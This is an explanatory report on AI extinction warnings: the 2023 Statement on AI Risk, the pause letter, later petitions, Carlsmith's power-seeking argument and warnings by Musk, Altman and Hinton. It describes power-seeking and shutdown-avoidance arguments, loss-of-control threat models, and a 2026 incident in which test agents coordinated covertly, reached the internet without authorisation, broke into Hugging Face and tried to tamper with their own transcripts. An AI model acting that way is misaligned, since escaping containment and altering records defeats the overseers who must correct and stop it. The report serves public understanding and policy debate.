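# Statements by AI researchers and company leaders that AI could cause human extinction, and how they have been received

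## What it means to say that AI could cause human extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about artificial intelligence (AI), the *Statement on AI Risk*. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ranks that risk with two other dangers to whole societies, pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those three are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general AI models.

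In this report, extinction risk means the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. An extinction warning is any public statement that this could happen, whether one person makes it or many people sign it.

These warnings are odd because so many come from people who build the technology and have kept building it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that frontier AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the paper names human extinction as the most extreme thing that could go wrong. The same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic,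 publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people were by then asking why anyone would race to build something its own builders think could destroy us.

AI developers have reasons to build the technology despite the risk. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build itself could bring "enormous good" in science and healthcare, but might also raise the risk of people losing control. Competition is another reason. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a race in which rivals deploy unsafe systems even though this serves nobody's interest. Neither reason explains how everyone would die, and neither does the 22-word statement. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction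 risk," we need to clarify how it could happen* that the public warnings of spring 2023 outlined no specific pathway to extinction and left "a generic sense of alarm".

A longer and more technical literature describes how AI could cause human extinction. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), discussion mostly focuses on two pathways. One is accidents and misuse, with a lethal new pathogen as the standard example. The other, which gets more attention, is AI systems that pursue goals contrary to human interests.

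### AI that people cannot stop

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote out the argument about goals as a list of premises. In shortened form, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether the following will all be true by 2070:

1. People can build, at an affordable price, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.
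2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and do great damage (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
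6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the ones above it are true, so the probability of the conclusion is the probability of premise 1, times the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on down the list. Someone who gave every premise 80 percent would give the conclusion about 26 percent. If they thought one premise was nearly impossible, the conclusion would be near zero regardless of the others. Much of the later disagreement is about individual premises.

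**Capability.** Premise 1 requires only that AI systems excel at some tasks that matter for power, even if they are poor at others. Most public warnings concern the more demanding idea of superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A common account of how it might arrive quickly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and each round speeds up the next.

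Whether the rounds really would speed up is partly a mathematical question. Chan and colleagues write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour. Once AI does all of the research, better software is equivalent to more or better researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

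Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and calculate that values in this range would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the 90 percent credible intervals for two of the three estimates extend below 1, and the calculation ignores limits on data and on computing power for experiments. Months-long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate could also slow the loop. The loop had not closed by August 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Carlsmith puts little weight on recursive self-improvement, and his premises can hold without it.

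**Goals.** *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the two claims on which premise 3 rests. The first is that it is difficult to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do. The second is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining power and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off. The argument does not require an AI system to hate people or be conscious, only to plan in pursuit of an objective that is slightly wrong. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or work against the people trying to contain it.

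**Control.** Premise 5 describes loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an evidence survey that governments initiated after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its somewhat wider definition covers systems that "operate outside of anyone's control" where regaining control is impossible or "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control includes cases where people passively cede control, as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

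A small-scale case of AI systems escaping their restrictions came to light in July 2026. OpenAI had assigned cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Agents from this group coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might go further and form networks outside their operators' infrastructure that nobody can easily contain. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the evidence so far concerns component abilities like these and does not show that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

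Carlsmith's list ends with humanity losing power, which does not necessarily mean extinction. An argument that AI could cause extinction needs a further premise, and the literature contains more than one.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes what it calls the human fragility argument. Human life depends on many physical, chemical and biological conditions, and most possible future states of the Earth would fail to meet at least one of them. A system that transformed the planet and that people could not stop would therefore probably make it unlivable as a side effect, unless somebody had taken care to prevent this. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory, adds that people would probably never regain control once they had lost it, so extinction could come at any later date.

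Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, thinks the last step demands a good deal more. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
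- the ability to keep going with no humans around to support it

There is disagreement over whether human extinction would require intent. Under the human fragility argument, no human or machine has to aim at extinction for it to happen. But Vermeer's team concluded that none of the scenarios it studied could happen by accident.

### People who use AI to kill

Misuse requires a person or group that wants mass death, but the AI doesn't have to be superintelligent or have misaligned goals. One such group, the cult Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues say its motive was to bring about the end of the world.

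AI would have to supply what such a group lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 people with the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could raise the number by orders of magnitude. They also describe an experiment of 2022 in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. (A candidate on a screen is still some way from a weapon, and chemicals do not copy themselves as viruses do.)

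The attack must also spread faster than people can defend against it. The example given of such speed is the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of being detected and sequenced.

Even if all of this were true, many or even most people could survive the plague. Extinction requires the disease to reach everyone. Vermeer points out that a pathogen with 99.99 percent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team still considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because a designer could probably combine pathogens to bring lethality close to 100 percent. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening.

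Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, for instance if somebody deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this overlap by sorting scenarios according to who intends the killing: a state, some other institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Survival requires people to prevent all five. The paper covers the death of "all or almost all humans", which is broader than extinction because it includes scenarios in which some people survive.

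### Extinction, existential catastrophe and recoverable disaster

Vermeer's team gives an example of extinction in the strict sense. It looked for ways to make the whole planet uninhabitable and concluded that carbon dioxide would not be enough, but that a few hundred megatons of certain much stronger greenhouse gases would be. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year. If an AI secretly organised the manufacture of these gases, people would have no refuge anywhere, even at the poles.

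Existential catastrophe is the broader term, covering both extinction and a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a permanent dystopia, in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers, but can never again change their society. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent disempowerment would amount to that.

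A disaster can be enormous and still belong in neither class. Vermeer's team considered an AI that launches all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and judged that the combined effects of blast, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild. On this analysis, nuclear war, one of the two risks to which the 2023 statement compared AI, would probably not cause extinction.

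These distinctions matter because people often answer a claim about one outcome with evidence about another. Carlsmith could be right that humanity may permanently lose power, even if Vermeer is right that an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone. People also use P(doom), slang for a person's stated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, to refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's figure, as Axios reported it, was for human extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his for things going "really, really badly", so averaging the two would be misleading.

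### Who is arguing

The warnings get much of their authority from academic AI scientists such as Hinton and Bengio. Warnings from company leaders are more puzzling, because these leaders are building the technology they warn about. Safety staff inside the companies, such as Hubinger, work on keeping their employers' systems under control, and some, like Coxon, leave and speak out. Advocacy bodies such as the Center for AI Safety organise statements and press for action. These groups overlap. For example, the 2023 statement lists Amodei, a company leader, under "AI Scientists".

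Other researchers work on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes and job losses. Bengio and colleagues report that scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI are well documented, though systematic data on how common they are is scarce. Some researchers who work on present harms, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, object to the prominence of extinction in public debate. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers of the 2023 statement called it crucial to address the effects people were already feeling.

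Most of these statements are addressed to governments. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

To make sense of the warnings, readers need to know exactly what these people said and signed, how probable experts think human extinction from AI is, and how they arrived at their estimates. They also need to know whether the warnings are credible, given that the probabilities may be guesswork and some of the speakers have products to sell, and whether the warnings changed what the public or any government did.

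## The joint statements: what each says and who signed

Between January 2015 and October 2026, AI researchers, company staff and public figures signed seven widely reported joint texts about advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed most of them. Extinction is the main subject of only one, the Center for AI Safety's sentence of May 2023, and two others mention it briefly. The measures the signers wanted range from more research to an outright prohibition.

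### Research in 2015, a pause in 2023

The earliest of the seven statements is an open letter that came out of a conference. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks to humanity, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The letter followed about a week later. CSER's announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), reports that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were initial signatories. CSER is a Cambridge University centre, and its three founders all signed.

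The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says that AI research is progressing steadily and that the benefits could be huge, perhaps including the end of disease and poverty. It recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". It refers to dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and names none. A longer document attached to the letter raises the possibility that people could lose control of superintelligent systems, but as a question for research.

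The letter was worded mildly enough that people who disagreed about the danger could sign it without committing themselves to the view that AI could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that superintelligence could destroy humanity, signed. So did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the media's attention to AI's risks was one-sided, and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Other signatories included the founders of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 15 January Musk announced $10 million for research grants of the kind the letter recommended. The institute's page now shows 11,251 signatures.

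Eight years later the institute published a much stronger request. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories could not agree quickly. The institute dated the letter 22 March 2023, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he and hundreds of others signed.

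Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce, to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They did not want to stop AI research in general. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that products already on the market could stay there.

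The signers give their reasons as four questions, asking whether to let machines fill our media with propaganda, to automate every job, to build nonhuman minds that could outsmart and "replace us", or to risk losing control of our civilisation. The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction". Perhaps "replace us" implies it, but the phrase could also describe a world in which people live on without influence, and it appears in a question rather than an assertion. Two of the four questions concern harms that had already begun in some form, and the first work in the letter's notes is a paper co-written by Timnit Gebru, a critic of the focus on extinction. The signers demand a pause for several reasons, so the letter's 31,810 signatures can't all be counted as extinction warnings.

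OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signers replied, "We agree. That point is now."

### What the sentence of May 2023 commits its signers to

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. Hundreds of people signed the sentence, which commits them to very little.

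"Mitigating" a risk means reducing it by any amount, so the word sets no target. The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" assumes that there is such a risk, so somebody who thought the chance was zero could not honestly sign, but almost anyone else could. Suppose a signer puts the chance at one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is eight million deaths, which seems like enough to make the risk a global priority. This person can sign next to somebody who thinks extinction is more likely than not, and the text would not show that their estimates differ by a factor of more than 500.

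The phrase "from AI" also leaves open how people would die. It covers both a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help and a superintelligent system that takes over the planet for some other use. The statement gives no date either. The accompanying press release refers to "advanced, future AI systems", which could mean five years away or fifty.

"A global priority" means one priority among several. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about how seriously governments should take AI, not whether AI is as likely to kill us or would kill as many people. The organisers blurred this distinction in their press release, which announced that scientists had warned of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That sounds like an estimate of the size of the risk, but the signers had agreed only about its priority.

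The comparison also doesn't establish which policies governments should copy for AI. They handle pandemics with disease surveillance, vaccines and quarantine, and nuclear weapons with treaties, inspections and deterrence. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, pointed to the international cooperation that has reduced the risk of nuclear war and called for the same level of effort. This was his own comment, and the signers did not endorse it by signing.

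All this vagueness made the list of names possible. Bengio and Stuart Russell had called for a pause in March. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ran companies that went on training larger models. They could all sign, and so could the US congressman Ted Lieu, Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a former president of Estonia, and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Almost any addition would have cost signatures. A stated probability would have put off everyone with a different figure, and a stated mechanism would have put off people who worried about some other one. If the organisers had added a six-month pause, they would probably have lost most of the company heads. (Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, might have stayed, since he signed the pause letter too.)

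But that also meant the signers settled almost nothing about what anyone should do. They took no position on a pause, licences for developers, a treaty, or how much of AI's benefit to give up for a given gain in safety. Without misquoting the sentence, the head of an AI company can cite it as a reason to fund the company's safety team, and a campaigner can cite it as a reason to shut the company down.

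### Common knowledge

The organisers wrote in a short preamble that it "can be difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks". They said they intended the statement to overcome this difficulty and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously.

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Without common knowledge, a hundred researchers at a conference could each privately think that AI might kill everyone, yet believe that the other ninety-nine would find the idea ridiculous. Nobody would speak up for fear of looking foolish, and everyone would take the silence as confirmation that they were alone in their view.

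Suppose a pollster questions all the researchers in secret and mails each of them the result privately. This helps a little, because each researcher learns that the worry is widespread. But none can be sure the others have read the letter, so speaking up still feels risky. A public list of names removes that doubt, because everyone can see that everyone else can see it. Someone who raises the subject can then point to Hinton, Bengio and the head of their own company.

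The sentence could serve this purpose without an argument, but it needed famous names that readers could trust were real. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by e-mail or personal contact. It also mattered that the signatories came from rival companies and countries, since a list drawn from one circle of friends would have shown little about how far the worry had spread.

A joint statement can make a worry common knowledge without spreading the reasons for it. Some people will have signed after studying the question for a decade, and others because Hinton had signed and they trust him. Each adds a name to the list, but the second group doesn't add independent judgements. The statement is therefore very good evidence that worry about extinction was respectable among AI scientists by 2023, but weaker evidence that the worry is correct.

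Employees of AI companies had more to lose from speaking out than professors did. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to let them criticise their employers over risks, The Hill reported. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Six of the 13 signed anonymously, which shows that the obstacle to speaking openly that the Center for AI Safety had described remained. Anonymous signatures also do little to create common knowledge of the concern, because colleagues cannot tell who among them shares it.

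A letter by scientists in September 2024 came closer to an extinction warning. They wrote that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", according to Fortune (2024), and called for national AI authorities and eventually an international body. This warning was also weaker than the May 2023 claim, since a catastrophe for all of humanity could leave survivors.

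### The prohibition proposed in October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, makes the most drastic demand of the seven statements. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

Extinction is mentioned only in the paragraph of context above the demand, at the end of a list of concerns that runs from economic obsolescence through disempowerment, lost freedoms and national security to "potential human extinction". The same paragraph returns to the aim of creating common knowledge. In 2023 the organisers wanted the world to know how many experts were worried, but now the aim was to show how many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence", which is a position on what to do.

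Under the condition about public buy-in, the prohibition would stand until the public consented, even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was perfectly safe. Someone who gives extinction a probability of zero could therefore support the statement because they think a few companies have no right to transform everyone's life without asking. This may help explain why the signers are so varied. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which carries a later date than the launch, names Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, an adviser to the Pope on AI, two evangelical leaders, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. It names no head of a frontier AI company.

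Russell commented that the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description covers the proposal's condition about safety but omits the one about public consent. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a ban. Russell added that, according to its own developers, the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He was using company leaders' earlier warnings to argue for restricting their work.

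Like the 2023 sentence, the statement leaves hard questions for others to answer. It doesn't specify who decides when there is a scientific consensus or how anyone would detect a secret project. It is also a little unclear about what would be prohibited. The context paragraph describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's release has "most", and a system could easily meet the looser description years before the stricter one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, tries to fill the gap. Signing the statement did not mean endorsing the paper's plan, which is an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications.

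### What company employees asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including a chief executive, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A much smaller group had signed a statement two years earlier, but it included no chief executive, and nearly half of its members withheld their names.

The signers say the leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research. If they are, the signers see a serious danger that AI will improve too fast for people to understand the new systems or keep them under control. They argue that society may then need to buy time, but that a company or country that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down at once. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to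 develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers asked for the means to slow AI development but did not say when to use them. Some of the press missed this distinction. A CNN report on 6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), opened by saying that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down. The comments that signers left on the website show that they did not all share that view. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would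 not become excessive.

Other signers hold much stronger views than the text expresses. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, called the competition a "deadly race" and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Gao's comment is an extinction warning or close to one, but the statement itself warns only of systems that people cannot understand or control and does not mention extinction.

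That omission may be why the statement was popular. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who would have preferred more explicit language about existential risk, argues that three choices widened support: the drafters separated preparing to act from acting, used "pacing" instead of the "pause" of earlier letters, and did not spell out the worst threats. This is hard to test without a rival version that people refused to sign. Sawyer's comment at least supports the point about preparation, because he would presumably have refused to ask for a slowdown outright.

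John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing that the organisers had given in 2023. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such knowledge could also help companies slow down together. Suppose that Anthropic would slow down if OpenAI did, and vice versa. If neither knew this about the other, both could still race ahead for years. It would not be enough for Anthropic to learn of OpenAI's willingness in private, because OpenAI would not know that Anthropic knew and would have no reason to expect a response. A public list with senior people from both companies solves this problem. Dealing with the temptation to cheat after everyone has promised to slow down would still require the verification and enforcement tools that the signers asked for.

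The signatories include senior leaders as well as staff. Amodei signed with four other co-founders of Anthropic, including Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The Indian Express article *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* also lists staff from Microsoft and Mistral. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Willison, a software developer and blogger, counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

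Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the initiative as companies, Anthropic more strongly. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* carries both responses. Anthropic wrote that its own research "points to the need for tools to deliberately pace the frontier of AI development", which is almost exactly the initiative's request. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" acceleration may be so high that the world will need to pace it. Thezvi counts both as endorsements, which seems fair, but OpenAI's reply leaves the date open, in nearly the same words that the pause letter had quoted against the company three years earlier. Senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta signed as individuals, which does not commit their employers.

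### The intelligence explosion paper and the containment letter

*Pacing the Frontier* requested tools without describing them. Chan and colleagues described them two months later, in a paper dated 28 September 2026. Their subject is an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Unlike the other six texts, this one is a paper with an argument, and the people named on it are authors rather than signatories. There are more than 20, including Pachocki, Clark, Hinton, Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft wrote in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not state company policy.

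The authors want governments to do three things.

- **See what is happening.** Auditors would work inside the frontier AI companies. The companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.
- **Be able to slow it.** The options include safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. Some research would take place only on networks with no connection to the outside. Countries would develop methods of verification in advance, so that they could later agree to slow down without fear of being cheated.
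- **Prepare everyone else.** This means emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological incidents, disruption of the labour market, geopolitical instability and loss of control.

Many of these measures would be worth having even if extinction were impossible, and the authors do not rely heavily on that risk. Extinction is their worst case, but the official summary goes only as far as superintelligent systems that "irreversibly escape human control and act to marginalize humanity", which falls short of extinction. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that the authors call an explosion far from certain. They argue for acting early because there may be no time left once an explosion has started.

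The last and narrowest of the seven statements came on 13 October 2026, when about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually be open to the public. The signers want developers to begin at once by keeping such systems off external networks, under independent oversight. They think voluntary commitments are not enough.

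A series of escapes from test environments, beginning with the attack on Hugging Face, prompted the letter. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, said that he and his colleagues drafted it after talking to people in both AI and computer security (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They warn that future incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure, but they also blame some past incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*). Better isolation would have stopped those incidents without any new theory of AI. The letter reads much more like a demand for proper laboratory safety than another extinction warning, though a reader who saw only the names Hinton and Bengio in a headline might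 mistake it for one.

### The seven texts compared

| Text | Organiser or authors | Signers | Asserts extinction risk? | Asks for what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | 11,251 | No, only "potential pitfalls" | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 | Not by name; asks whether nonhuman minds might "replace us" | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
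| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds of experts and public figures | Yes, with no probability, date or mechanism | That reducing the risk be a global priority; no specific policy |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 71,390 or more | Only in the context paragraph, as a "potential" outcome | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support |
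| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it | 1,324 company employees by 2 August | No; warns of systems beyond human control | US support for tools that could slow automated AI development |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | More than 20 authors | Yes, as the most extreme outcome | Oversight of automated AI research, ways to slow it, emergency plans |
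| Containment letter, October 2026 | David Lie and other scientists | About 400, from 34 countries | None in press accounts; warns of worse cyber incidents | Containment standards, an incident register and an international body |

The numbers of signers are not comparable. The Future of Life Institute let members of the public sign its letters through a form on its website, and on the pause letter's page it asks people to write in if their signature "has been added in error". The total for the superintelligence statement includes 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's own list of letters gives 134,015 for the same statement, almost twice the figure on the statement's page. Totals like these measure how widely a petition circulated. The 1,324 employees are more informative as a group because they all work for companies that the request concerns.

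In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety listed executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". At Meta, both Zhao and Dawn Song, the company's vice-president for AI research, later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Song had already signed the May 2023 statement as a Berkeley professor.

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, has been more consistent. He signed the 2015 research letter, though people sometimes write as if he had refused every joint statement. He did not sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, and HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă* noted that he had no part in the intelligence explosion paper. He did not sign the containment letter either. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures,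 and the letter's signers agree with him about some of them.

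## Warnings by individual researchers and company leaders

Individual warnings can be more specific than joint statements, which need wording that hundreds of people will sign. An individual can give a date, describe how people would die, or demand that a particular company stop. Two of the earliest individual warnings came from men who later co-founded OpenAI.

### Musk and Altman before OpenAI

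In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably our "biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it, but he explained little else about how AI would harm people. According to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, he was also increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight, perhaps international.

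Sam Altman, who then headed the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone, whereas a superhuman machine could. Such a machine might kill people without being evil, because they were using resources it needed or could switch it off. He compared this to the way we wash our hands because bacteria get in our way, though we bear them no ill will. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had also learned that programs often achieve their objectives in ways nobody predicted.

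This is an extinction warning in the strict sense, and it makes much the same argument about goals that Carlsmith later broke into premises. Altman would not give a date, writing that it was hard to have strong opinions about whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away, but he called dismissing the danger because it seemed distant "sloppy, dangerous thinking". In June 2015 he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reports that he also said that as president he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research.

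### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, and the *New York Times* published his reasons on 1 May. He wanted to criticise the industry more freely, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He told the newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

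Early reports of Hinton's departure from Google mainly covered concerns other than extinction. The headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) is about how hard it is to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (DW, 2023) mentions convincing hoaxes and Hinton's view that scientists should make sure they can control AI before they expand it further. He signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction four weeks later.

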